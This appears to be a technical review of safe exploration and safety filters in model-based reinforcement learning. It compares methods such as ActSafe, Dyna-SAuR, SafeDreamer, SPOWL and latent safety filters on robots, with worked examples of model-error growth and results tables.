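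Constraining exploration speeds up learning only if the reward lies inside the region the agent is allowed to explore. In the cart-pole task, the agent earned its reward near the centre of the track and the danger was at the ends, so time spent at the ends was mostly wasted. If the reward were beyond a dangerous stretch of track, the constraint would slow learning or prevent it entirely.

The constraint also had little effect on performance in a harder test, in which a simulated humanoid had to walk through a field of poles without hitting them or falling. ActSafe performed about as well as OpAx, with far fewer violations.

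### When should exploration help?

Suppose the only reward is at the far end of a corridor, 100 steps from the closed end where the agent starts. An agent that moves one step forwards or backwards at random needs 100² = 10,000 steps on average to get there. One that heads for unfamiliar places could arrive in little more than 100. But if each step closer to the end earned a point, a greedy agent would soon learn to walk straight there, and an exploration bonus could only slow it down.

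ActSafe's results fit this pattern. It beat a greedy learner when rewards were sparse, but with Safety Gym's ordinary rewards it did not beat LAMBDA, which has no exploration phase. Some of that gap may be due to ActSafe's caution.

Exploration should also give a larger speedup when the initial safe set is small, because a greedy agent would keep using the best policy in that set and collect much the same data each time. ActSafe's theory predicts this benefit, but none of the experiments above tested it by varying the size of the initial safe set.

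Strong pessimism works against exploration, because both depend on the same measure of uncertainty. In the version of ActSafe for camera images, the disagreement between the models is the exploration reward, but λ times the same disagreement also counts towards the safety budget. Ignoring discounting, this sets a limit on exploration:

total disagreement in an episode ≤ (budget − predicted cost) / λ

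With a budget of 25 and a predicted cost of 5, an agent with λ = 2 can encounter up to 10 units of disagreement per episode. With λ = 10 it can encounter only 2, even if the unfamiliar places are harmless. The limit matters less as the models improve, because the same places then produce less disagreement. But the models will take a long time to improve if the agent is very pessimistic at the start.

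Exploration also has to be worth the computing time it takes. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so twice the data takes eight times as long. SAMBA's exploration score measures the effect of removing each observation in turn, and calculating it directly would take time proportional to the fourth power of that number. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues found a shortcut that reduces this to the cube, which makes the calculation thousands of times faster with 5,000 observations. SBSRL tests every candidate plan in 30 sampled models, but each of its pendulum and cart experiments finished in under 1.5 hours on one graphics card.

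## What happens when the dynamics model is wrong?

A safety check that relies on a dynamics model can make two kinds of error. In a *missed disaster*, the model predicts a safe outcome but the action leads to disaster. In a *false alarm*, the model predicts a disaster that would not have happened, and the program blocks a harmless action.

### What each error costs

When a false alarm blocks a safe action, the agent loses some time or reward, along with the data that the action would have provided. Without that data, the mistake can go unnoticed indefinitely. A missed disaster is obvious as soon as it happens, but it can no longer be prevented.

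Suppose a missed disaster costs M, a false alarm costs F, and an action has probability p of ending in disaster. Allowing the action costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of disaster. By the same formula, MBHI's threshold of 0.96 would be right only if a false alarm were 24 times as bad as a disaster, which Xu and colleagues presumably don't believe. They treat the blocker's output as a measure of how close a state is to the danger zone, so it is better read as a score than as a probability. The threshold therefore doesn't indicate how much risk the agent is taking.

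Because dangerous actions are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million proposed actions are dangerous, and the check classifies 99% of the dangerous actions and 99% of the harmless ones correctly. It will miss one dangerous action and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

### How small errors grow

Each step of an imagined rollout starts from the state predicted at the step before, so errors carry forward. Suppose a single prediction is never wrong by more than e. After one step, the imagined state is within e of the real one. In the second step, the model adds a new error of up to e, and it also starts from a slightly wrong state. If the real dynamics can stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor L per step, the old error becomes at most L × e. Writing Eₖ for the error after k steps,

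Eₖ₊₁ ≤ L × Eₖ + e

Starting from E₀ = 0 and applying this k times gives

Eₖ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = e(Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the errors simply add up to ke. With e = 0.001, the largest possible errors are:

| Stretching factor L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1.2 | 0.026 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 6.6 |

MBHI's ten-step check lets a puck at top speed stop about 0.08 short of the black area. With L = 1.2, the prediction error after ten steps could be 0.026, which fits within that margin. After 20 steps, it could be 0.19, which is more than the puck's braking distance of 0.144. A prediction that far ahead could place the puck outside the black area when the real puck is already too close to stop before entering it.

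The bound can be far too pessimistic, though. For an object like the puck, where each push changes its speed and its speed changes its position, L is about 1.62 and the bound after ten steps is about 0.20. Adding up the position and speed errors directly gives at most 0.055, because the error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps rather than exponentially. Exponential growth is more realistic for an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, where a small difference in angle quickly becomes a large one.

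The bound can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the one-step error stays below e throughout the rollout. Once the imagined states leave the region covered by the training data, the error may be much larger.

### Why planning makes model errors worse

A planner chooses the action sequence with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose sequences that the model overrates. Suppose MBHI's planner compares 128 sequences that would all actually score 50 points, and the model's errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The planner will choose the sequence that the model overrates most, and its predicted score will be about 63 on average, even though the model has no overall bias.

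The same selection can make a safety check fail. Suppose all 128 sequences are dangerous, and the model independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rating each one as safe. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%, and a planner looking for a safe sequence would then choose a dangerous one.

Training a policy on imagined rollouts has a similar effect, spread over many updates. Whenever the model wrongly predicts that a risky shortcut is safe, the policy receives imagined reward for taking it and learns to take it more often. In ordinary model-based learning, real experience eventually corrects this, because the agent tries the shortcut and the recorded outcome makes the next model more accurate. If the shortcut ends in disaster, the correction comes only after the disaster has happened.

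STEVE, the learning algorithm used in MBHI, reduces the effect of bad predictions on learning. It estimates future reward from rollouts of several lengths and weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. For example, two estimates with variances of 1 and 9 get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But MBHI's safety check doesn't use these weights, so an uncertain prediction counts as much as a certain one.

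Xu and colleagues tested how well the planner works with a less accurate model. They started the puck at ten points around the obstacle, sent it towards the obstacle at top speed, and measured how often the planner prevented a collision. They ran the test with a fully trained dynamics model and with one that had received only its initial training. MBHI's planner did better than two simpler planners, and its performance fell less with the weaker model. The planner's scoring rule favours sequences that stay far from recorded unsafe states, which leaves some room for prediction errors.

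### Networks that are wrong together

An ensemble helps only if its networks disagree where they are wrong. For any prediction,

average squared error = (ensemble mean − truth)² + variance between the networks

The program can calculate the variance, but it can't calculate the first term without knowing the truth.

Suppose the puck crosses an unfamiliar sticky patch. Four networks predict its next position as 0.320, 0.321, 0.320 and 0.321, but it stops at 0.305. The small variance makes the prediction look reliable, yet the squared error of the mean prediction is almost 1,000 times that variance. The networks agree because they were all trained on data from the same smooth floor. Pessimism doesn't help here, because it relies on the worst of the four predictions, and all four are too high.

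Adding more networks to the ensemble makes the variance estimate steadier but doesn't remove the error the networks share. In the version of ActSafe for camera images, As and colleagues define the set of plausible models as just the ensemble's members. This exposes it to the problem, because the true dynamics will almost never exactly match one of a few neural networks.

### The knowledge boundary

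*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *knowledge boundary* for the edge of the region where a world model predicts reliably. Beyond this boundary, the model produces *hallucinated rollouts*, which don't match what the environment would do. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted and true rewards differed by almost a factor of five after seven imagined frames.

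One paper describes a vicious cycle in which a policy trained on hallucinated rollouts explores badly, so it collects poor data and the model stays inaccurate. To break the cycle, the paper's method adds five small networks to the world model DreamerV3 and measures how much the networks' predictions disagree. This disagreement serves as both an exploration bonus and a filter that removes the least reliable rollouts from the policy's training data.

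Disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so the filter compares each imagined state with others at the same depth. It flags a state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that step, and discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. This worked better than a single threshold for every step.

The bonus and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 in a simulated motorway driving task, and the combination did best. The method also had the highest score in four of six robot control tasks and four of five Atari games. However, the driving results are less encouraging for safety:

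| Method | Reward | Distance (m) | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ (model-free) | 154 | 95 | 2,419 |
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 | 2,449 |
| HarmonyDream | 413 | 426 | 3,128 |
| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 | 3,064 |

Filtering out hallucinated rollouts made the agent better at its task but not clearly safer. The car drove 28% further than with DreamerV3, but crash intensity was 25% higher, so the intensity per metre was about the same. The car also used its brakes about a third as much as with DreamerV3. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign of stable driving, but don't discuss the increase in crash intensity.

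The method was not designed for safety, and nothing checks the agent's real actions. When the filter discards an uncertain rollout, the policy gets no penalty for heading that way, and the bonus may still reward it. The filter's threshold is also relative to recent rollouts, so if the model is wrong in the same way everywhere, the filter will discard few of them.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

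Dyna-SAuR, the learned safety filter from Eisele and colleagues, penalises uncertain rollouts instead of discarding them, so it treats leaving the region where the model's uncertainty is low as a failure.

The program applies two limits to the uncertainty in each rollout. If a single prediction by its seven-network ensemble is too uncertain, the rollout ends and the filter is penalised. If the total uncertainty across the rollout is too high, the rollout ends without a penalty, since its later steps are unreliable but the agent hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

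The filter's score also gives an estimate of how long the agent can stay in the region. The filter earns 1 point per step and loses 100 on leaving, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If its expected discounted score is Q, the expected number of steps before leaving is at least

log[ (1 − Q(1 − γ)) / 2 ] / log γ

A score of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps in the model, and a score of 80 to at least 229. These figures hold in the real environment only if the model is accurate throughout the certain region.

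Eisele and colleagues checked whether the models were accurate where they were certain, using the cart that has to balance a pole while driving to a goal. They compared five successive models with the true dynamics on two grids of 6,561 states each, testing 32 actions in every state. Wherever a model was certain, its one-step error was below 0.01. Each model was also accurate in a much larger region than the one where it was certain, so its uncertainty estimates erred only by flagging accurate predictions as unreliable.

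This is good evidence, but it comes from only two flat slices through a four-dimensional space and covers only single steps. Even with no stretching, errors of 0.01 could add up to 1.0 over 100 steps, while the goal is only 0.7 from the end of the track. The errors can't have added up that much, because the cart failed at most once per training run. The filter also receives the cart's real position at every step, so it can correct for earlier prediction errors.

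Infoprop-Dyna is the most informative comparison because it uses similar imagined rollouts and the same initial data but has no safety mechanism. It earned more reward than any of the safe methods in both the cart task and a walking task, but had at least 100 times as many failures as Dyna-SAuR. So a good model of uncertainty did not keep the agent safe without a filter.

The results also depended on where the imagined rollouts started. For the cart, 30% of the filter's rollouts started from states shortly before earlier imagined failures, where a correction might still be possible. Another 65% started from states in high-reward rollouts, where an overcautious filter would do the most harm. When Eisele and colleagues started every rollout from the task's normal starting states, failures increased and performance fell slightly.

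### How far can safe exploration go?

Yang and colleagues use a method called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) to study how far an agent can enlarge its safe region. SEE represents uncertainty as a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. A *feasible zone* is a set of these pairs in which every possible next state is safe and leaves the agent an action that keeps it in the zone.

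The method repeats these steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every action in the zone and replace each set of possible results with the one that really occurs.
3. Outside the zone, remove results that would require the environment to change faster than a limit L allows.
4. Stop when neither the zone nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues call this point the *equilibrium*.

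As an example of step 3, suppose a push takes the puck to 0.320, and a combination of state and push 0.01 away has three possible results: 0.300, 0.325 and 0.350. If L is 1, the result can differ from 0.320 by at most 0.01, so only 0.325 remains. If L is 3, it can differ by up to 0.03, so all three remain and the agent has learned nothing about that combination.

Finding every result that could be removed in step 3 is computationally intractable in general, so the program uses a simpler test that may leave some of them in. The test keeps the model more uncertain than necessary, but it never removes the true result if L is large enough.

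Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three small simulated tasks and found no safety violations. The table shows how much of the largest possible feasible zone it found:

| Task | Limit L | Rounds | Share of zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed on a line | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Position and speed on a line | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Position and speed on a line | 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
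| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3.00 | 10 | 96% |

In the first task, which resembles a one-dimensional puck, raising L from 1.90 to 2.00 shrank the zone from all the safe combinations to about 1% of them. A slightly too cautious assumption can therefore stop almost all exploration.

When the true limit is unknown, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the zone is a reasonable size, without going below the true limit. But it is hard to know when to stop, and if L falls below the true limit, the program may remove the real result from the model and the zone may keep growing into unsafe places. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating L from recorded data, but this would miss any abrupt change not in the data.

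Yang and colleagues built each initial model by drawing a ball of possible results around the true result, so the model always included that result. Because the tests never used a wrong model, the lack of violations is weak evidence about what would happen with one. The experiments are better evidence of how far the zone can grow when the model is correct.

An agent can stay safe even when the true dynamics are outside the set the model considers possible, as long as the model's worst prediction is at least as bad as what would really happen. For example, a model that underestimates a car's brakes would be wrong but safe, while overestimating them could be disastrous.

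### Where do the first data come from?

SEE's results also depend heavily on what the agent knows at the start. In the first task, Yang and colleagues gave it the exact dynamics for some combinations close to the resting state. The agent found 0.4% of the feasible zone when it knew 15 of the 6,355 combinations in advance, and the whole zone when it knew 39.

Learned models get this initial knowledge from data, and most of the methods covered so far collect at least some of that data without protection. ReQueST starts with random actions, MBHI starts with 100,000 random steps, and ActSafe uses a warm-up of 200,000 steps in its tests with camera images. Dyna-SAuR's walking robot needs 4,000,000 steps, which would take a real robot about 56 hours at 20 steps per second.

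The walking robot needs so much data because its filter has to evaluate large regions of possible actions at once, and the model has to be accurate for every action the filter allows. The robot has six motor controls and the cart has one, so dividing each control into five levels gives 15,625 possible actions for the robot and five for the cart.

The ActSafe paper notes that the warm-up was less than 5% of its data. But the warm-up can still contain a large share of the disasters. If disasters were 20 times as frequent per step then as afterwards, about half of them would happen during the warm-up.

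The warm-up doesn't make the comparison between methods unfair, because As and colleagues gave every method the same one. But it weakens the claim of safety during learning, because an experiment that counts disasters only after the warm-up shows just that the agent can stay safe once it has a reasonable model. Researchers should also report the disasters during the warm-up, or explain how a real system would avoid them.

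MBHI may not have needed its random steps, since the human oversight phase for the puck would have produced about as many transitions. Xu and colleagues say these transitions could also train the dynamics model, but they left them out to keep the comparison with other methods fair. However, the agent was attempting disasters during the oversight phase, so a real system would still need someone to stop it in time.

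Researchers usually suggest getting the first data from a simulator, existing logs or safe demonstrations. For a robot whose basic mechanics are known, Yang and colleagues suggest building the initial model by varying uncertain properties such as mass and friction over a plausible range. This works if the range includes the true values and the engineers haven't left out something important, such as a loose joint. In simulation, ActSafe stayed safe when the robot's motors and the floor changed after training, which supports this approach for known kinds of change.

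Training on logs is less well tested. Eisele and colleagues say that recorded data from any controller could replace Dyna-SAuR's initial data. But every second action in the initial data was random, and the logs of a carefully operated machine would cover far fewer of the possible actions. A fair test would be to train Dyna-SAuR on ordinary logs and measure the size of the region where its model is certain.

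The evidence for safe demonstrations is stronger. Vignola and colleagues' race car learned from recordings of safe but mediocre driving, and Rahtz and colleagues' agent stayed about as safe after the researchers removed every fall from its training data. But in both cases, people or an existing controller could already do the task safely. A new kind of robot may have no such controller, and its first movements would then need physical protection, such as a harness or a padded room.

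## Does the approach carry over to large world models and present-day agents?

Passive safety inspection has carried over to real robots that work from camera images, and Google DeepMind has used a video model to look for unsafe robot behaviour before deployment. Active exploration has made much less progress. None of the hardware-tested systems below chooses which real experience to collect in order to predict disasters better.

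### How a world model predicts danger from images

The puck's state fits into a few numbers, but a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152. A world model avoids predicting every pixel by working with a compressed version of the image, called a *latent state*:

1. An encoder turns the image into a latent state, which might contain a few hundred numbers.
2. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Repeating this produces an imagined rollout.
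3. A cost network estimates how unsafe each predicted latent state is, and a critic estimates the cost after the rollout ends.

A decoder can turn latent states back into images for people to look at, but the safety check doesn't need them.

Compression can remove information that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent state, and a safety check then has to treat them alike. If the encoder keeps a cup's position but not whether the cup is full, the check must either stop the robot from tilting empty cups or let it spill full ones. According to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), the encoder, the dynamics network and the decoder can each fail separately, and the later stages amplify earlier errors. A better dynamics network therefore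 can't make up for information the encoder has discarded.

### SafeDreamer and Nightmare Dreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added costs to the world model DreamerV3. One version of their agent uses model-predictive control. It predicts the cost of each candidate action sequence over H steps and scales this up to an episode of L steps:

estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) × L

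For example, a 15-step plan with a predicted cost of 0.03 has an estimated cost of 2 over a 1,000-step episode. If enough candidates are within the budget, the planner keeps the most rewarding of them. Otherwise it keeps the candidates with the lowest cost. It then generates similar sequences and repeats the process. Another version trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts instead of planning, as SMBPO does.

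Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, with five training runs per task. After two million steps, the version without planning earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, at a 94.3% lower safety cost. The quality of the world model also mattered a lot, since changing the size of its latent state, or how strongly training rewarded accurate image reconstruction, had a large effect on how well the agent reduced safety costs.

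But in a task with moving obstacles, even a planner with access to the true simulator struggled to stay safe. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the planner's short look-ahead and lack of a critic.

*Nightmare Dreamer*, a later system by Oseni, Wang and colleagues, uses its world model more like MBHI does. It trains one policy to earn reward and another to keep costs low. Before each action, it predicts what the reward-seeking policy would do over the next H steps and adds the predicted costs to the current cost. If the total exceeds the safety budget, the safe policy acts instead.

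A policy trained only to avoid costs might stand still. To prevent this, Oseni and colleagues train another network to distinguish the safe policy's actions from the other policy's, and reward the safe policy for actions that this network misclassifies as the other policy's.

Nightmare Dreamer was tested on two simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a boundary. It reached almost zero cost. It trained for one million steps, while the other algorithms trained for ten million, and the paper reports a nearly 20-fold improvement in efficiency. However, the other algorithms were all model-free. In SAMBA's experiments, nearly all of the saving over model-free methods came from having a model at all, so these results don't show how much switching between policies contributed.

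### Near-zero cost after training, but not during it

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a third agent, SPOWL, which also combines a planner with a safe policy. It plans only three steps ahead and uses critics to estimate what happens after that. It carries out a planned action only if the critics rate it at least as rewarding and at least as safe as the safe policy's action.

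SPOWL also replaces the fixed cost limit in planning with the average predicted cost of the safe policy's own plans. This limit falls as the policy improves. Latyshev and colleagues found that a low fixed limit stopped the agent from exploring and a high one led to many violations. If the limit allows one violation in every three-step plan, for example, a 200-step episode could contain about 70.

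Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer using position and distance readings instead of images. The table gives the reward and cost per episode after five million steps. The last two columns show the total cost of training, calculated from the paper's reported average cost per step. A cost of 1 normally means one unsafe step.

| Task | Reward: SPOWL | Reward: SafeDreamer | Final cost: SPOWL | Final cost: SafeDreamer | Training cost: SPOWL | Training cost: SafeDreamer |
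|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 66,500 | 80,000 |
| Reach a goal, more hazards | 13.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 140,000 | 110,500 |
| Push a box | 18.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 51,500 | 35,500 |
| Press buttons | 10.0 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 134,500 | 79,500 |
| Reach a goal by car | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 56,500 | 63,500 |
| Reach a goal on four legs | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 143,000 | 130,000 |

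SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer in all six tasks, but SafeDreamer had a lower final cost in four of them. Some of SafeDreamer's low costs come from agents that barely did the task, such as the four-legged robot. In a seventh task, with another four-legged robot, SafeDreamer couldn't begin collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps.

Safety costs during training matter more for safe exploration. Even in its safest task, SPOWL accumulated a cost of more than 50,000 before it became nearly safe. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge early violations as a limitation. If each unsafe step were a disaster, neither method would be usable outside a simulator.

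All three agents use their models to check or improve the actions they would have taken anyway. SafeDreamer and SPOWL reward some randomness in the policy, which adds variety but doesn't target the places where the model is uncertain. ActSafe's image-based version does target those places.

### Safety filters on real robots

A *latent safety filter* checks a robot's actions inside a world model's latent space. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Because a spill is easier to recognise in a picture than to define with a formula, they trained a classifier l on labelled images. The classifier gives a latent state z a positive score if it is safe and a negative score if it represents a failure.

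The filter also has to recognise when a spill has become unavoidable. Leaving out discounting and randomness, it learns a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min[ l(z), max V(z′) ]

where z′ is the next latent state and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. V is therefore the worst score the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe. Suppose the robot has pulled the bag up too sharply, and even the best response leads to scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. V is already −0.3 at the first of these states, although nothing has spilled yet. This is the same idea as Thomas and colleagues' irrecoverable states, learned from images.

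In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, V dropped below zero 14 steps before the neighbouring blocks had fallen over completely.

The method is a passive inspection in which the world model predicts the next latent state before each action. If that state's value, V, is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a safety policy, trained together with V, takes over.

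Nakamura and colleagues first checked the filter on a simulated car whose true dynamics were known, so they could calculate exactly which states were unsafe. The filter missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms in about 2.7% of the safe ones.

The test on the real arm deliberately used a policy that tended to lift the bag from the wrong end. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. With a good policy, one Skittle fell out in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 runs without it, so the filter wasn't safe merely because it blocked everything.

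The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags are stiffer, and their contents move differently. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the dynamics network had no data on how they behave.

### Uncertain predictions and confidently wrong ones

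*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats uncertainty about unfamiliar situations as a kind of failure. In one example, a world model that had never seen a car enter a forbidden area predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side. The paper's filter, UNISafe, avoids such hallucinated rollouts by penalising predictions on which an ensemble disagrees, much as Dyna-SAuR does.

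They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but one attempt in five still failed. Seo and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded attempts that had knocked the tower over, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

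UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold using recordings that it didn't train on. This comes with a statistical guarantee that limits how often the filter flags familiar situations by mistake, but not how often it misses a disaster.

The models in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction, as in the example of the puck on a sticky patch. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and UNISafe did not prevent the car from crashing.

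Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. It uses recent prediction errors to set a margin around the next predicted latent state, then judges the action by the lowest value V within that margin. When the car reached the slippery patch, the errors jumped, the margin grew and the safety policy took over in time.

The program sets a margin meant to cover 80% of errors. It starts with a permitted miss rate of 0.2. Whenever an error exceeds the margin, this rate falls by 0.04, which widens the next margin. Otherwise the rate rises by 0.01. The two adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the margin.

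Cao and Bansal ran hardware tests with a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed successful and failed attempts under three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many failed attempts. When the camera images reached the world model ten steps late, the best competing filter rescued half as many as Cao and Bansal's.

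Their theorem is less reassuring than these results. It limits the share of steps at which the error exceeds the margin. With the settings used on the real arm, a ten-second run at 15 steps per second gives a limit of

0.20 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.56

and the guarantee holds with a probability of only 75%. More than half of the errors could therefore exceed the margin without violating the theorem. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the recordings used to set up the filter, which may not be true once the filter starts changing what the robot does. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and don't claim a formal safety guarantee. It needs an early error to warn it, so it would give little protection against a disaster that followed the first wrong prediction.

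### From a simulated humanoid to a real one

A filter trained in simulation has the further problem that real images look different. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained filters to keep a walking humanoid robot away from obstacles, using a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both. Each came in versions with and without a world model. Li then tried them on a real robot, 1.32 metres tall, before any training on real data. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

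| Sensors | World model | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 49% | 100% |
| Camera | No | 30% | 80% |
| Camera | Yes | 27% | 80% |
| LiDAR | No | 20% | 30% |
| LiDAR | Yes | 23% | 20% |
| Both | No | 18% | 20% |
| Both | Yes | 19% | 20% |

The real test was harder, because Li always put a bin close to the robot's direct path. Compared with no filter, the camera filter without a world model prevented 39% of collisions in simulation but only 20% on the real robot. The corresponding LiDAR filter prevented 59% in simulation and 70% on the real robot. Distances measured by a laser probably change less between simulation and reality than the appearance of a room does.

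Adding a world model made little difference. Each filter had only ten real runs, so the gap between 20% and 30% is a single collision. But a filter can learn to predict danger directly from its sensors, as these results and Lipton and colleagues' fear model illustrate.

### Looking for unsafe behaviour in a video model

In 2022, ReQueST's world model for three-dimensional scenes was too inaccurate to check a finished agent, but video models have since improved enough to make such checks useful. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given series of movements. The robot's policy chooses movements based on the generated images, so the team can test it without moving the real robot.

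The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's policy on five tasks. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also added unfamiliar objects, toys or a coloured cloth to the scenes. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, although this figure comes from only a few conditions.

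A simulator that underestimates success can miss dangers. If it wrongly predicts that a robot will fail to pick up a knife, it won't show what the robot would have done with it.

To look for unsafe behaviour, the team used a language model to select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as a request for "the bottle" when several are on the table and one is unsafe to handle. An image editor added the hazard to a picture of a real scene, and the video model showed what the policy would do. The team reproduced examples of the unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

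This is a simple form of disaster search because it varies the scene and the request without using an optimiser to make the outcome worse. The reproduced examples show that the simulator can find real problems, but not how many it misses. The 1,600 trials don't show this either, because they measured success at ordinary tasks. To estimate the miss rate, the team would need to test scenes that looked safe in the simulator, using harmless substitutes for the hazards.

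### Agents that use computers

A language-model agent could make a similar prediction before deleting a file or sending a payment. It would describe the likely result and choose another action if it judged that result unacceptable. Huang and colleagues suggest using language models as world models to make them safer, but only as future research. None of the experiments above tests this, so they provide no direct evidence of how often such predictions would be wrong.

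Computer tasks differ from robot tasks in ways that could help or hurt this approach. A language model's training text describes many accidents, so the model may predict that a command will erase a disk without ever having run it. A program can also copy a computer's files and try a command on the copy first, which a robot can't do with physical objects. But a copy gives no protection when the action affects the outside world, as a payment or an email does. The screen also may not show whether a backup exists, so a harmless deletion and a disastrous one can look identical.

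If the same model proposes an action and predicts its result, the same error can affect both. A useful test would therefore count the harmful actions that the model predicted to be harmless, as well as measure how accurately it predicts the next screen. Even if the model made no such mistakes, the test would need about 300 harmful actions to show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions.

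### Who chooses the real data?

In all three of the robot-arm experiments, the researchers decided in advance what real data the world model would learn from:

| Task | Recorded attempts | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| Skittles | 1,300 | 1,000 of random movement, 150 without spills, 150 with spills |
| Jenga | 720 | 150 of random movement without contact, 480 successes, 90 failures |
| Tomato | 500 | 350 successes, 150 failures |

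All three sets included failures, which Nakamura and colleagues consider necessary for predicting unsafe outcomes. After the tests in the table above, Li trained the humanoid's filters further on 157 real recordings, but a person chose the robot's movements by remote control. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), which trains a driving policy inside a world model, also uses a fixed set of recordings.

*MEND* (2026) comes slightly closer to active exploration. It detects the model's hallucinated predictions and can save them for later training. But it finds only the errors that happen to come up, and doesn't send the robot to look for others.

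Seo and colleagues name safe exploration as a next step, and suggest rewarding the robot for visiting places where its world model is uncertain. Their current filter blocks actions with very uncertain results, so the robot would have to start with uncertain actions that the filter still allows, then improve its predictions enough for the filter to allow new ones. Jenga would be a good test, since a fallen tower does no harm. Researchers could give two robots the same number of practice moves, let one choose the moves it expects to learn the most from and the other choose at random, and compare how many collapses each world model failed to predict.
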